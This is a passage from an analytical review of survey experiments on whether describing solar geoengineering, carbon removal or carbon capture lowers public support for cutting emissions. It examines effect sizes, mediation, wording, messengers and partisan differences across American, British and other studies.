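Respondents' beliefs changed more than their policy views did. Reading about geoengineering lowered agreement by 0.144 SD with the idea that technology offers a good chance of completely solving global warming within 50 years without significant cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. It raised agreement by 0.195 SD with a statement that, without action on emissions now, dealing with global warming will probably require "unproven technologies with harmful consequences". Both changes were highly significant, even after a correction for testing several outcomes.

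The fall in belief in a technological fix is the more interesting of the two changes. It fits the idea that a sober account of a fix can lower people's expectations of it. The decarbonization text also lowered this belief, but by less. The larger change, in agreement that delay means risky technology, partly reflects reading comprehension. People had just read that scientists were studying a risky method because emissions cuts work slowly, and the statement nearly repeats that.

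Belief in a technological fix may have little effect on policy views, which would explain why support for prevention did not clearly rise when people lost some of that belief. Even if the link were fairly strong, with people whose belief is one SD lower supporting climate policy 0.3 SD more, a 0.144 SD fall in belief would raise support by only about 0.04 SD. This experiment could not reliably detect a change of that size, which is close to the small rises it measured.

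The order of the questions may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Respondents answered the questions about beliefs before they rated the policies, so the control group, too, had been asked to consider risky, unproven technologies.

Worry about global warming rose by 0.036 SD among people who read about geoengineering, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.066). It was clear only among those who read the geoengineering text alone. People who read both texts were 0.079 SD more convinced than the control group that cutting emissions would limit warming, while those who read only about geoengineering were, if anything, less convinced. Describing geoengineering may slightly weaken people's confidence in cutting emissions unless the description comes with a reminder that cutting emissions works.

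The researchers had planned to exclude 32 people who finished unusually fast or slowly and 139 who missed an attention check. They instead reported results for everyone, and excluding those people made no real difference to the results.

### Who moved

The two American experiments differ on who responds to news of geoengineering. In the carbon-tax vote, support rose among egalitarians and communitarians. In the later experiment, support fell slightly, if at all, among liberals and rose slightly among others. It rose by about 0.12 SD among people who had said they were only slightly or not at all concerned about global warming. The estimate was also more positive among people who doubted that humans cause most of the warming.

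Antoan and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since liberals already supported the policies more and had less room to report a rise. This is a sensible explanation of their own pattern, but it can't explain the carbon-tax vote. Only about 20 percent of egalitarians there opposed the tax without the summary, and the summary seems to have persuaded nearly a third of them. More than half of hierarchical people opposed it, yet the summary didn't reduce their opposition. A ceiling also can't lower anyone's support, so if the slight fall among liberals is real, it must have another cause.

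The experiments may conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. The carbon tax had a stated monthly cost, whereas the index of eight policies included nuclear power, which many conservatives like. When the researchers analysed each policy separately, the geoengineering text had a nearly significant effect on only two. One was nuclear power, where the effect was positive. Reading about one ambitious technology may make people more favourable to another, which could raise the index among conservatives without changing their opposition to a carbon tax. That would also fit Fairbrother's finding that British conservatives came to trust climate science more without becoming more willing to pay energy taxes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the breakdown by policy was exploratory.

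Most of these differences may be noise. In the later experiment, the differences between subgroups had p-values of 0.059 for ideology, 0.051 for concern and 0.055 for beliefs about the cause of warming. These three comparisons largely contrast the same people, since liberals also tend to be concerned about the climate and to attribute warming to human activity, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The researchers did predict that complacent people would respond more, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. The unadjusted contrast between worldviews in the carbon-tax vote, however, could easily be chance. Neither pattern is firm enough to predict which groups will respond in future experiments.

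People's own predictions don't settle the question either. Corner and Pidgeon had a representative British sample read an argument either for or against the idea that geoengineering poses a moral hazard. Climate sceptics were more likely to agree that the prospect of geoengineering would make them less motivated to change their behaviour. In the American experiment, the people least concerned about the climate shifted, if anything, in the opposite direction. The British sceptics may have been reporting that they weren't very motivated to begin with.

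### From public opinion to experts

Antoan and colleagues conclude that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research on geoengineering, provided the public hears realistic messages about it. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, called this "a huge leap" on a geoengineering mailing list. He finds it intuitive that a short text has a small effect on opinion, but he objects that public opinion may have little to do with how geoengineering affects climate policy, which he expects elites to decide. He points out that most Americans already tell pollsters they want faster emissions cuts, and that this has not been enough to produce them.

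He is right that the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment counts against crowding out among the public, which opponents of the research have often warned about, but it provides little evidence about delay by governments or companies.

A survey of researchers comes a little closer to studying the people who shape policy. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, asked 253 climate and geoengineering experts to divide a global climate budget for the years up to 2030. On average they gave 54 percent to cutting emissions, 28 percent to adapting to climate change, 12 percent to carbon removal and 5 percent to methods such as solar geoengineering. Experts in solar geoengineering and related methods gave their own field about 1 percentage point more than other experts did, but they did not give less to cutting emissions.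 More than a quarter of the experts in these methods gave their own field nothing.

The experts chose their own fields, so this was not an experiment. Those who chose to study geoengineering may already have been unusually worried about the climate, which could mask any tendency for the work to make them complacent. About half the respondents worked at German institutions, where the debate is more critical of geoengineering than elsewhere. Respondents also divided a fixed budget, so they could not indicate that they wanted to spend less on climate policy overall. Carbon-removal experts gave about 3.6 points less to cutting emissions. This difference was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty range extends to nearly 10 points less.

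The researchers compared the experts with 1,617 members of the German public who had watched a short video about stratospheric particles. The comparison covered only perceived risks and benefits. Fifty-nine percent of experts called the risks very large, compared with 46 percent of the public, and experts were also more likely to answer "don't know". The larger the risks members of the public saw, the smaller the benefits they tended to see, which suggests that they judged the technology by a general feeling about it. The experts' answers showed no such link. If that general feeling drives the public's reactions, a description that makes the technology sound appealing could also lower people's sense of its dangers, even without mentioning them.

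### Surveys in other countries

Researchers have surveyed people about solar geoengineering well beyond Europe and the United States, but mostly to learn what they think of the technology. *Public attitudes to solar radiation modification* (Sugiyama, Asayama and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 600 people each in Australia, India, Japan and the Philippines, randomly assigning them to one of two scenarios for 2030. In one, countries were cutting emissions and planned to add a little geoengineering. In the other, the cuts had failed and countries planned large-scale geoengineering. Respondents answered the questions about climate action before they read the scenario, so the otherwise good design could not test whether geoengineering crowds out support for climate action.

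*Public Perceptions and Support of Climate Intervention Technologies* summarises a much larger survey by Baum and colleagues, which randomly assigned 30,284 people in 30 countries to read about one of three categories of climate technology. Irvine notes in *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering* that people in poorer countries were less concerned about side effects than people in richer ones, but more concerned that solar geoengineering would undermine emissions cuts. This second concern is a prediction about what others will do, so it doesn't show crowding out.

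Testing for crowding out in these countries would require different questions from those in the American experiments. When Sugiyama and colleagues asked whether governments should do more about climate change, 68 percent of Filipino respondents chose the strongest answer, "much more", compared with 24 percent in Japan. A ceiling effect would therefore distort answers to that question far more in the Philippines than in Japan.

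## Survey experiments that describe carbon removal and carbon capture

Carbon removal is in some ways a stronger test of crowding out than solar geoengineering, because if news of any fix makes people complacent, news of removal should. Removal would take the carbon dioxide that causes warming out of the air, while solar geoengineering would leave it there. A new forest or a machine that filters air is also less frightening than particles in the stratosphere. In the terms of the earlier model, respondents should therefore expect removal to deal with more of the harm (a higher f) and see less harm in the fix itself (a lower H).

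The evidence that reading about carbon removal reduces people's support for climate policy is weak. An experiment in 2017 suggested that it does so by reassuring them, but the same researchers found little or no effect when they tested the idea again.

### Four descriptions of carbon removal

Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues ran the 2017 experiment with 984 American adults. Some were in a control group, and the others read one of four texts:

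- a text about carbon removal in general, which named no method
- a text about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground
- a text about direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air
- a text about reforestation

The researchers measured how threatening people found climate change and how much they supported policies to cut emissions. People saw climate change as less of a threat after reading about bioenergy, direct air capture or carbon removal in general, and people who saw less of a threat supported the policies less. The researchers concluded from these two links that learning about carbon removal indirectly reduces support. The pattern was stronger among conservatives than liberals. Reading about reforestation had no such indirect effect, and it increased support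 among conservatives.

EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, announced the result more boldly. It asked whether knowing about carbon removal could put efforts to cut emissions at risk, and answered "yes". Kim Wolske, one of the researchers, said hearing about removal undermines support even among moderates and liberals. She suggested that people may think "we can continue to burn fossil fuels and remove that carbon later". This is a plausible account of crowding out, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the announcement implied, because it found an indirect effect rather than a measured fall in support.

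### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect of a text is the difference in support between people who read it and people who didn't. The indirect effect is the part that comes about because the text changed something else, in this case perceived threat. The direct effect is whatever is left over. If a is the change in threat that the text causes, b is the change in support that goes with each unit of threat, and c is the direct effect, then:

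total effect = a × b + c

Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.3 standard deviations (SD), and people who perceive one SD less threat support climate policy 0.5 SD less. The indirect effect on support is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 SD. The table shows what a survey of 200 readers and 200 non-readers might find in two invented cases, with approximate 95 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
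|---|---|---|---|
| Threat is the only route | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.05) | 0 (−0.17 to +0.17) | −0.15 (−0.35 to +0.05) |
| The text also raises support in another way | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.05) | +0.15 (−0.02 to +0.32) | 0 (−0.20 to +0.20) |

In the bottom row, the two effects cancel out. The text lowers support by reassuring people, but it also raises support, perhaps by making the problem seem more solvable. A politician who wanted to know whether the text would reduce votes for a carbon tax could ignore the indirect effect.

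In the top row, no effects offset each other and the total effect equals the indirect effect, but only the indirect effect is statistically significant. People's support for climate policy varies for many reasons unrelated to threat, which makes the comparison between readers and non-readers less precise. The calculation of the indirect effect excludes most of this variation.

Campbell-Arvai and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. If they divided 984 people evenly among five groups, they compared about 200 readers of each text with about 200 people in the control group, so they could easily have missed a total effect of 0.1 SD. Their main conclusions concern the indirect effect, and they put the plain comparison of support between groups in a supplement.

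The extra precision depends on the assumption that b, the link between perceived threat and policy support, is causal. The researchers randomly assigned the texts, so they can attribute any clear change in perceived threat to the texts. But they did not randomly assign how threatened people felt, so the link between threat and support is only a correlation. Trust in scientists, for example, might lead someone both to see climate change as dangerous and to support a carbon tax. If trust explained half of the correlation in the example, the indirect effect would be −0.075 SD, not −0.15. Opposition to climate policy could also lead people to see less threat. According to the theory that Fairbrother tested in Britain, conservatives doubt climate science largely because they dislike the regulation that seems to follow from it.

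The direct effect has the same weakness as the adjusted result in the carbon-tax vote, because researchers calculate it by comparing readers and non-readers who reported the same level of threat. If the text reassured its readers, those who still reported high threat were probably unusually worried beforehand and likely to favour climate policy anyway, which would make the direct effect look too positive. In some cases, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found positive direct effects that partly offset the indirect ones, and this bias could have produced part of them.

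The difference between conservatives and liberals also depends on b, the link between perceived threat and support for climate policy. The main statistical model let this link vary with people's politics but treated each text as lowering everyone's sense of threat by the same amount. The stronger pattern among conservatives therefore shows that their support was more closely tied to how threatened they felt, and is not evidence that carbon removal reassured them more.

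### Why reforestation might be different

These problems affect the reforestation result less, because there was no sign that the text worked through perceived threat. The rise among conservatives therefore comes from something close to a simple comparison of people who read the text with people who didn't. But that comparison includes only the conservatives in two groups of about 200 people, and the researchers tested several texts across the political spectrum, so the rise could be due to chance.

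If the difference is real, it may have arisen, as EPIC suggests, because people thought forests would remove too little carbon to make climate change less threatening, or because reforestation seemed more natural. Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, studied Americans' views of ten technologies and found that naturalness increases support for them. However, naturalness better explains why people like reforestation than why they would want more emissions cuts, since a person who likes forests because they are natural could still decide that planting them makes a carbon tax unnecessary.

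Familiarity may be a simpler explanation for why the reforestation text did not reassure people. *Perceptions and communication* (Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the 2026 *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report, finds that planting forests is the best-known removal method. Most people already know that trees absorb carbon dioxide, so they learn little from a text about reforestation that could change their view of the threat. A machine that filters the air may be new to them. Familiarity would not explain why the reforestation text increased support among conservatives.

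### Separating the fix from the problem

Five years later, Hart, Campbell-Arvai and the same two colleagues tested whether the results of such experiments depend on what else the text contains (*Moral hazard or not?*, 2022). Descriptions of carbon removal often begin with the damage from climate change, which could alarm readers and hide any reassurance from the technology. The researchers therefore ran two experiments that separated the information about climate damage from the information about carbon removal.

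The first experiment, part of a national American survey on energy and the environment, tested a message about carbon removal alone. In the second, one group read about carbon removal, another about the impacts of climate change (such as heat waves, flooding and rising seas), and a third about both. The fourth was a control group.

The group that read only about climate impacts is a salience control for the group that read about both the impacts and carbon removal. Without it, researchers might have attributed alarm to the information about carbon removal when the descriptions of floods and heat waves had caused it.

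The text about impacts increased perceived threat and, indirectly, support for climate policy. The removal text had little effect on either, with or without the information about impacts, so Hart and colleagues found no sign of crowding in through alarm. The first experiment showed a possible fall in support, but it was very small and depended on whether they adjusted for political ideology. In a randomised experiment, this adjustment shouldn't change the estimate much. If it changes the conclusion, the result was probably close to the threshold for significance, or chance had put more conservatives in one group. In either case, the fall is weak evidence of crowding out.

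The newer experiments undermine the first step of the 2017 argument, that reading about carbon removal makes climate change seem less threatening. If reading about it barely changes perceived threat, it can't change policy support much by that route. In the invented example, a text that lowered perceived threat by 0.05 SD instead of 0.3 would have an indirect effect of −0.025 SD. The experiments don't show why the earlier texts seemed more reassuring. Information about climate damage can't be the whole explanation, because the removal text had little effect even without that information. The texts and samples also differed, and the 2017 result may have been partly due to chance.

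In the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), the University of Michigan's announcement of the work, Hart said that "even when moral hazard effects occur they are likely to be very small" and that communicators shouldn't worry too much about them. This is a large retreat from the "yes" of 2017, and it deserves more weight because it comes from the same team.

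The eight experiments by Austin and Converse, which covered both carbon removal and solar geoengineering, also found little convincing evidence of "weakened resolve", their term for people becoming less committed to cutting emissions after hearing about a technology. Austin's master's thesis, *Geoengineering and Licensing* (2020), describes seven experiments with 1,985 people. These are probably among the same eight, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. She measured how urgent people felt it was to cut emissions and how motivated they were to act in environmentally friendly ways, and found no convincing drop in either after people read neutral descriptions of the technologies.

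The measure of urgency is useful because a person who finds climate change less threatening should also feel less urgency about it. Austin looked for this reassurance and did not find it. Her conclusion covers only responses immediately after reading, and hearing the same promise for ten years might affect people differently.

### What people expect carbon removal to do

Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 American adults about policies to support carbon removal. On the whole, respondents expected such policies to reduce the country's use of fossil fuels and increase its use of renewable energy. Scott-Buechler concludes that the public sees removal as a complement to other climate action and shows little awareness of any moral hazard among political elites.

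This result is reassuring about people's intentions, but the experiment didn't test crowding out. Scott-Buechler randomly varied who backed a law to invest in removal, and did not compare people who had heard of removal with people who hadn't. The expectation she found could even make people complacent, because someone who believes that a removal law will reduce fossil fuel use by itself has less reason to support a carbon tax as well.

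Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood carbon removal. When asked about its benefits, 242 people mentioned cleaner air, nearly as many as the 250 who mentioned jobs. Most removal methods take out carbon dioxide but don't reduce soot or smog. People who expect benefits that removal can't deliver may overrate it, and so support too little prevention. But many others were sceptical. The most common worry, which 244 people raised, was the cost and who would pay it, and 144 doubted that removal would work well enough.

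Respondents supported the removal law less when a fossil fuel company endorsed it and more when an environmental group did. Those who heard about the company's endorsement also expected the law to do less for renewable energy than those who heard about a local leader's endorsement, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). This suggests that when an oil company promises to remove its carbon later, some people will trust the promise less instead of relaxing about emissions. Respondents may have taken the company's stake in the law as evidence about what the law would do. The results don't show that they felt pressured, so they aren't evidence of reactance.

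Scott-Buechler found that opinion on the industry's role in carbon removal split deeply along party lines, and that concern about the climate predicted distrust of the industry better than party did. The people least suspicious of the industry's promises may therefore be those who were already least worried about the climate.

### What the public hears about removal

Most people know little about carbon removal, and Bellamy and colleagues warn that survey opinions about it may therefore change easily. This makes the null results harder to interpret. A short text should be most likely to change minds when people know almost nothing about the subject, so it is informative that the texts changed so little. But people who have just learned of an idea may not yet connect it with how they feel about a carbon tax, and they might do so later if politicians they trust made the connection for them.

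Bellamy and colleagues reviewed 75 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 and call the evidence on moral hazard "mixed". They are asking what shapes attitudes to carbon removal, including whether people dislike it because they fear it will delay emissions cuts. People could have that fear without becoming less willing to cut emissions themselves, so "mixed" doesn't mean that experiments on crowding out have split evenly. Bellamy and colleagues also find that moral hazard now gets a smaller share of researchers' attention, as they turn to practical matters such as cost and how to govern projects.

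The same chapter provides some evidence of what people read outside experiments, from a sample of articles in eight major newspapers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Fewer than 5 percent presented removal as an alternative to reducing emissions, and more than three-quarters mentioned at least some of the main sources of emissions that need to be cut. Experimental texts that present emissions cuts as still necessary are therefore close to ordinary news coverage, while those that present removal as a substitute are closer to what an advertiser might say.

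Mentioning both carbon removal and emissions cuts may not be enough to prevent crowding out. In *Beyond 'doing both'* (2025), Markusson and colleagues argue that the common phrase "we need to do both" is empty unless the speaker explains what it means. They want communicators to say that removal can play only a minor part compared with emissions cuts. In the earlier model, this would keep f low, whereas "do both" leaves f unspecified. The argument is sensible, but the effects in surveys are small, so there is little crowding out for better wording to prevent. Sloot and Bostrom (2024) tested several ways of describing one removal method in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*. Merk and Wagner found that messages about removal on Facebook had little influence.

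### Carbon capture at power plants and factories

Carbon capture is easy to confuse with carbon removal. A quarter of the newspaper articles that Bellamy and colleagues examined mentioned capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and only just over half of those clearly distinguished it from removal. Even Hart referred to "things like carbon capture" when he summed up his experiments on removal.

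The difference matters for crowding out because capture competes more directly with other ways of cutting emissions. A coal plant that captures its carbon dioxide can keep burning coal, so a voter who believes capture works may see less need for wind and solar power. Capture is also partly a form of prevention, because it reduces emissions at their source. A fall in support for renewable energy could therefore mean that people have become complacent, or only that they prefer another way of cutting emissions.

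*Non-transformative climate policy options decrease conservative support for renewable energy* (2023), by the sociologists Thomas Marlow and Kinga Makovi, seems to be the only survey experiment that directly tests whether carbon capture reduces support for other climate policy. They asked 2,374 liberals and conservatives about a renewable energy policy, which some saw alone and others saw alongside a carbon capture policy. According to *Carbon Capture Policy Option Reduces Conservative Support Renewables Study Finds*, an article on the left-wing American website Daily Kos, the capture policy made no difference to liberals but lowered conservatives' support for renewable energy. Marlow and Makovi adapted the capture policy from an ExxonMobil press release, so its wording was closer to corporate promotion than to balanced information.

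This is clearer evidence of crowding out than any of the carbon removal experiments provide, but the cause may be partisanship rather than reassurance. Conservatives who saw both policies also thought fewer Republicans would support the renewable one. They may have seen carbon capture as their own side's policy and renewable energy as the other side's, even though the text named no party. That would lower their support for renewables without making them less worried about the climate or more confident that capture works.

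Participants may also have compared the two policies they saw together. Someone who would accept a wind subsidy on its own might rate it lower next to a policy she likes better. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a group that sees the renewable policy next to one that is unrelated to climate but that conservatives also like. If support for renewables fell in that group too, the promise of capture would not be the cause. Researchers could also ask participants to rate how serious climate change is, since reassurance should lower that rating but party loyalty need not.

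The experiment shows that a proposal based on oil companies' language can reduce support for a competing policy among the people most open to it, at least when the two appear side by side. It can't show why the companies promote carbon capture, although Daily Kos treats the result as confirmation that they do so to delay the shift away from fossil fuels.

Other experiments on capture tested whether people will accept the technology. Pianta, Rinscheid and Weber (2021), in *Carbon Capture and Storage in the United States*, tested support for different policies to promote carbon capture. Merk, Nordø and colleagues, in *Don't send us your waste gases*, described a hypothetical storage project to people in Germany and Norway, and varied which country the carbon dioxide came from and which country would store it. Neither experiment tested whether hearing about capture reduces support for other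 emissions cuts.

That leaves one experiment, in one country, which described carbon capture in promotional language. It is unknown whether a balanced description would also lower conservatives' support for renewable energy.

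## How the wording of the promise and the messenger change the result

The carbon capture experiment used language adapted from an ExxonMobil press release, so the wording may have contributed to the result. Other researchers have tested the effect of wording by describing one technology in several ways. In one American experiment, support for cutting emissions fell when people read that solar geoengineering would leave little else to do, and also when they read that it could be a disaster. Most other changes in wording barely changed support for emissions cuts, though some affected what people thought of the technology.

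### A near-complete solution, a partial one or a disaster

Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans short newspaper-style articles about solar geoengineering. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022), in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, quote the phrases that distinguished the three versions:

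- *Major solution:* with geoengineering, "we wouldn't have to do much more" to prevent the most serious damage from warming.
- *Partial solution:* geoengineering would help for a time, but people would still have to do more.
- *Disaster:* "playing with the climate at such a grand scale could be disastrous".

People who read about a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emissions cuts less. This is what we would expect if the article reassured them, and it also follows from the earlier model if readers believe what they read. The woman who would pay $40 a month under a carbon tax expected the fix to remove 10 percent of the harm. If an article convinces her that it will remove 90 percent, her benefit from the tax drops from $45 to $5. If it convinces her that the fix will remove only 15 percent, the benefit is $42.50 and she still supports the tax. Raimi and colleagues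 found that the partial-solution article was "less susceptible to moral hazard effects".

The major-solution article described a powerful technology, but it also gave readers a conclusion about prevention, very close to what the researchers then asked them about. Some of the fall may therefore reflect ordinary persuasion, as when people support a tax less after reading that it is unnecessary. To separate persuasion from the effect of the promised technology, researchers could add an article that describes an equally effective technology and lets readers decide what it means for emissions cuts.

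The disaster article's effect is harder to explain. Readers considered geoengineering riskier, and their support for emissions cuts fell. If fear of a fix makes people want to avoid needing it, support should have risen. Perhaps a frightening account of one response to climate change makes people warier of climate policy in general, or more fatalistic. Either way, the result counts against the idea that crowding in comes from fear of the technology. The German offset experiment provided only thin evidence for that idea. But the researchers did not randomly assign how risky people found geoengineering or how much they worried about the climate, so their account of why support fell has the same weakness as the indirect effects in the 2017 carbon removal study, which Raimi also worked on.

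Later papers disagree about whose support fell. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, write that the major-solution article reduced support among conservatives and moderates but had no effect on liberals. Raimi and colleagues say in their abstract that geoengineering can reduce support among "both conservatives and non-conservatives". Both accounts can be true if the fall among non-conservatives came from moderates. The abstract is the better authority, and it shows that the fall was not limited to conservatives, but it does not show that liberals changed their minds. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland report that all three articles weakened belief in human-caused climate change among conservatives and moderates, but that is a different outcome, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about policy.

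The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size. Bolsen, Palm and Luke also describe the participants as a convenience sample, meaning they were easy to recruit and not a cross-section of the country. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between articles, but the fall could be larger or smaller among Americans as a whole.

The wording probably explains much of the contrast with the 2024 four-group American experiment, which found no fall in support after a balanced description. That experiment took policy questions from Raimi and colleagues, so differences in the policies are unlikely to explain the contrast.

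### Optimism that readers may not believe

An optimistic text does not always have this effect. In a British experiment, Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 people a factsheet on geoengineering that ended with a quotation from an invented atmospheric scientist, Professor North. In one version, he was pleased that geoengineering would require no green taxes or changes in behaviour, so people could "carry on driving our cars and flying our planes". In another, he warned that talk of a "Plan B" would distract from cutting emissions. In the control version, he only described the technology.

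Neither argument changed people's support for geoengineering or made them say they were less inclined to change their own behaviour. The warning did make readers slightly more likely to think that *other people* would lose motivation.

With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of 0.2 SD, and it did not measure support for policies such as a carbon tax. Readers may also have distrusted the cheerful professor, and a promise of this kind should reduce support for prevention only if people believe it. Every factsheet stated that most of the technologies did not yet exist and were likely to have serious side effects, and readers found the warning more convincing than the optimistic argument.

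The Cultural Cognition Project's text was at least as optimistic. According to Skeptical Science, it expressed no doubt about how well geoengineering would work and said the technology would "spare consumers and businesses from the heavy economic costs" of regulation. Yet Corner and Pidgeon report that people who read about geoengineering in that experiment were slightly more concerned about climate risks than the control group. Raimi and colleagues found that people worried less after reading their major-solution article, and found no sign that reading about geoengineering made conservatives less sceptical about climate change. The results may differ because the studies used different texts, samples or questions. Optimistic descriptions can reassure people, but there is only weak evidence that they usually do.

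### Direct air capture as a necessity or a choice

Sloot and Bostrom tested less extreme wording in descriptions of direct air capture. Their 2,891 American participants answered a short survey to get past paywalls on news and sports websites. Everyone read a brief introduction to the technology. The researchers then varied two further texts independently, so some people read both, some read one and some read neither.

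The first, on necessity, described direct air capture either as *essential* for halting global warming in time or as *dependent* on what the world does in the next ten years, since rapid cuts in fossil fuel use now would reduce reliance on it. The second, on timing, described it as removing either *past* emissions, which nobody can now prevent, or *future* emissions, so that burning fossil fuels would not add to the carbon dioxide in the air.

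The dependent and future texts come closest to presenting removal as an alternative to prevention. Sloot and Bostrom expected both to make people more worried that removal would prolong the use of fossil fuels, and so less willing to support it. They expected the essential text to increase support. Average support for using the technology on a large scale, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| | No timing text | Past emissions | Future emissions |
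|---|---|---|---|
| No necessity text | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Essential | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| Dependent | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.15 |

Sloot and Bostrom report that support was significantly lower among people who read only the future text or only the essential text than among people who read no extra text. Each difference was about a third of a point, or a little under 0.2 SD. They had expected the future text to lower support, but had expected the essential text to raise it. The table suggests a simpler pattern: the group that read no extra text was unusually favourable, and the other eight groups were much alike. Averaged across the necessity texts, support was 4.14 with the past text and 4.13 with the future text, so there is no sign that timing itself mattered.

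The procedure may have contributed to this pattern. Only people who read an extra text had to say how far they agreed with it, which could have made them more critical. Chance could also have raised the average among the 322 people who read neither text.

In the measure closest to support for prevention, participants divided a single budget between direct air capture on one side and renewable energy and energy efficiency on the other. On average they slightly favoured renewables and efficiency, and none of the texts significantly changed the split. The groups were large enough to make this null result informative. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent range for the difference between everyone who read the future text and everyone who read no timing text extends about 0.1 SD on either side of zero. The texts also made no difference to participants' belief that removal would prolong the use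 of fossil fuels, or to their worry about climate change, which should have fallen if any of the texts had been reassuring.

This experiment shows that wording made little difference once people had heard of direct air capture. It doesn't show whether hearing of the technology affects support for prevention, because everyone in the main analysis had read the introduction. The budget question also required people to spend the whole sum on climate measures, so nobody could use it to say that removal made climate spending less necessary.

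### "We need to do both"

Markusson and colleagues object to vague calls to "do both" carbon removal and emissions cuts, and they arrange such statements from vague to precise. Carbonfuture, a carbon removal company, is at the vague end. It compares the climate to an overflowing bath, where turning off the tap is essential but someone must also unplug the drain, and doesn't say how much each would contribute. Other companies and researchers add that emissions cuts must be rapid and deep. The insurer Axa goes further and puts reducing emissions "first and foremost".

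Markusson and colleagues think even this is too imprecise. They want writers to acknowledge that removal can play only a minor part, and also to state which sectors may still emit, how much and until when, and which industries have obstructed emissions cuts. In one example statement, they point out that the world emitted 59 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, far more than removal could handle even with every available resource.

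Their evidence comes from quotations in scientific, government and corporate publications, and from earlier research on how reliance on removal could delay emissions cuts. They cite estimates that such delay could add 0.3 to 1.5°C of warming beyond the 1.5°C target. They did not test how readers respond to the different statements, and they accept that careful wording will not solve the problem without regulation, public planning and separate targets for removal and emissions cuts.

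Experiments on the public offer only limited support for Markusson and colleagues' advice. In Raimi and colleagues' comparison, support for emissions cuts held up better when people read that geoengineering was only part of the answer. But in Sloot and Bostrom's dependent text, participants read that faster cuts would reduce the need for removal, which is close to what the advice recommends. Reading this did not lead them to put more of the budget into renewables and efficiency.

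But Markusson and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments and companies, which these experiments did not test. A company that makes a vague promise to "do both" can plan for large removals in 2045 without saying how much it will cut emissions by 2030. A stated limit on removal would make that omission harder to hide, even if it did not affect ordinary readers.

### Bad news has more effect than good news

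Descriptions of risk affect people's opinion of the technology much more than descriptions of it as natural or unnatural. Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner described solar geoengineering to Americans as either natural or unnatural and found that the description made no difference to their attitudes.

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland randomly assigned 1,075 Americans to eight groups and measured their support for research on solar geoengineering on a seven-point scale. The control group read a short definition. Others also read either a favourable paragraph, in which scientists recommended research into a fast and relatively cheap way to gain time, or an unfavourable one about droughts, famines and damage to the ozone layer. In a separate earlier test, people rated the two paragraphs about equally effective (4.92 and 4.81 out of 7).

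The favourable paragraph did not significantly change support for research, whereas the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.85 points. Among people who read both, support was 0.60 points lower than in the control group. They always read the unfavourable paragraph second, which may account for some of its greater influence, but the order can't explain why the favourable paragraph had so little effect by itself.

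A text that gives equal space to benefits and risks may lower readers' opinion of the fix, which would make crowding out less likely. Americans who read the balanced description in 2024 did become less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. The null results from experiments that used balanced information are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a one-sided promise.

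They may still be a good guide to how people respond to the news. Bolsen and colleagues examined 71 American news articles about solar geoengineering from 2014 to 2022 and found that 87 percent discussed how risky it might be, usually stressing danger over safety. About 40 percent raised the concern that it could weaken efforts to address the causes of climate change. Few Americans who learn about the technology from such articles will conclude that little else needs to be done about climate change.

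The same researchers then tested how long the effects of wording last by surveying people immediately after they read about stratospheric particles and again five days later. A favourable text raised support for the technology by a little over a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and an unfavourable one lowered it by about one point. Support fell by 1.17 points in a third group, which read a more emotional text that mentioned Hansel and Gretel, warned of "rogue actors" and suggested that oil companies might back the idea for profit.

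Five days later, among people who had received no new arguments, the effects of the favourable text had disappeared. Most effects of the ordinary unfavourable text had also disappeared, although its readers were still more likely to believe that the technology could distract society from a permanent solution. Only the emotional text still lowered support for the technology and for research on it.

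Neither of these experiments measured support for emissions cuts, so they can't show whether the fall in support that Raimi and colleagues found would have lasted. If optimism about a fix generally fades within a week, a single article should do little lasting damage to support for a carbon tax, but an advertising campaign that repeated the promise for years could do more.

### Who makes the promise

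In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) varied both the message and the messenger. They surveyed 2,123 American voters in December 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which shows people several short descriptions with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately.

Each respondent saw five descriptions of a messenger presenting solar geoengineering. The messenger was a think-tank researcher or a podcast host, aligned with either the Democrats or the Republicans. The messenger presented the technology as a *substitute* that would cool the planet without requiring everyone to keep cutting emissions, as a *complement* to cutting them, or, in what Magistro and colleagues call the *moral hazard* message, as a hope that might delay the cuts.

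The messenger's party mattered most. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust rose from 3.04 to 4.07 when the messenger belonged to their party, and Democrats' trust rose from 4.51 to 5.77. Support for geoengineering rose by about 0.4 points in both parties. Democrats trusted a researcher slightly more than a podcaster, but the messenger's profession had no effect on Republicans' trust or on either party's support for geoengineering.

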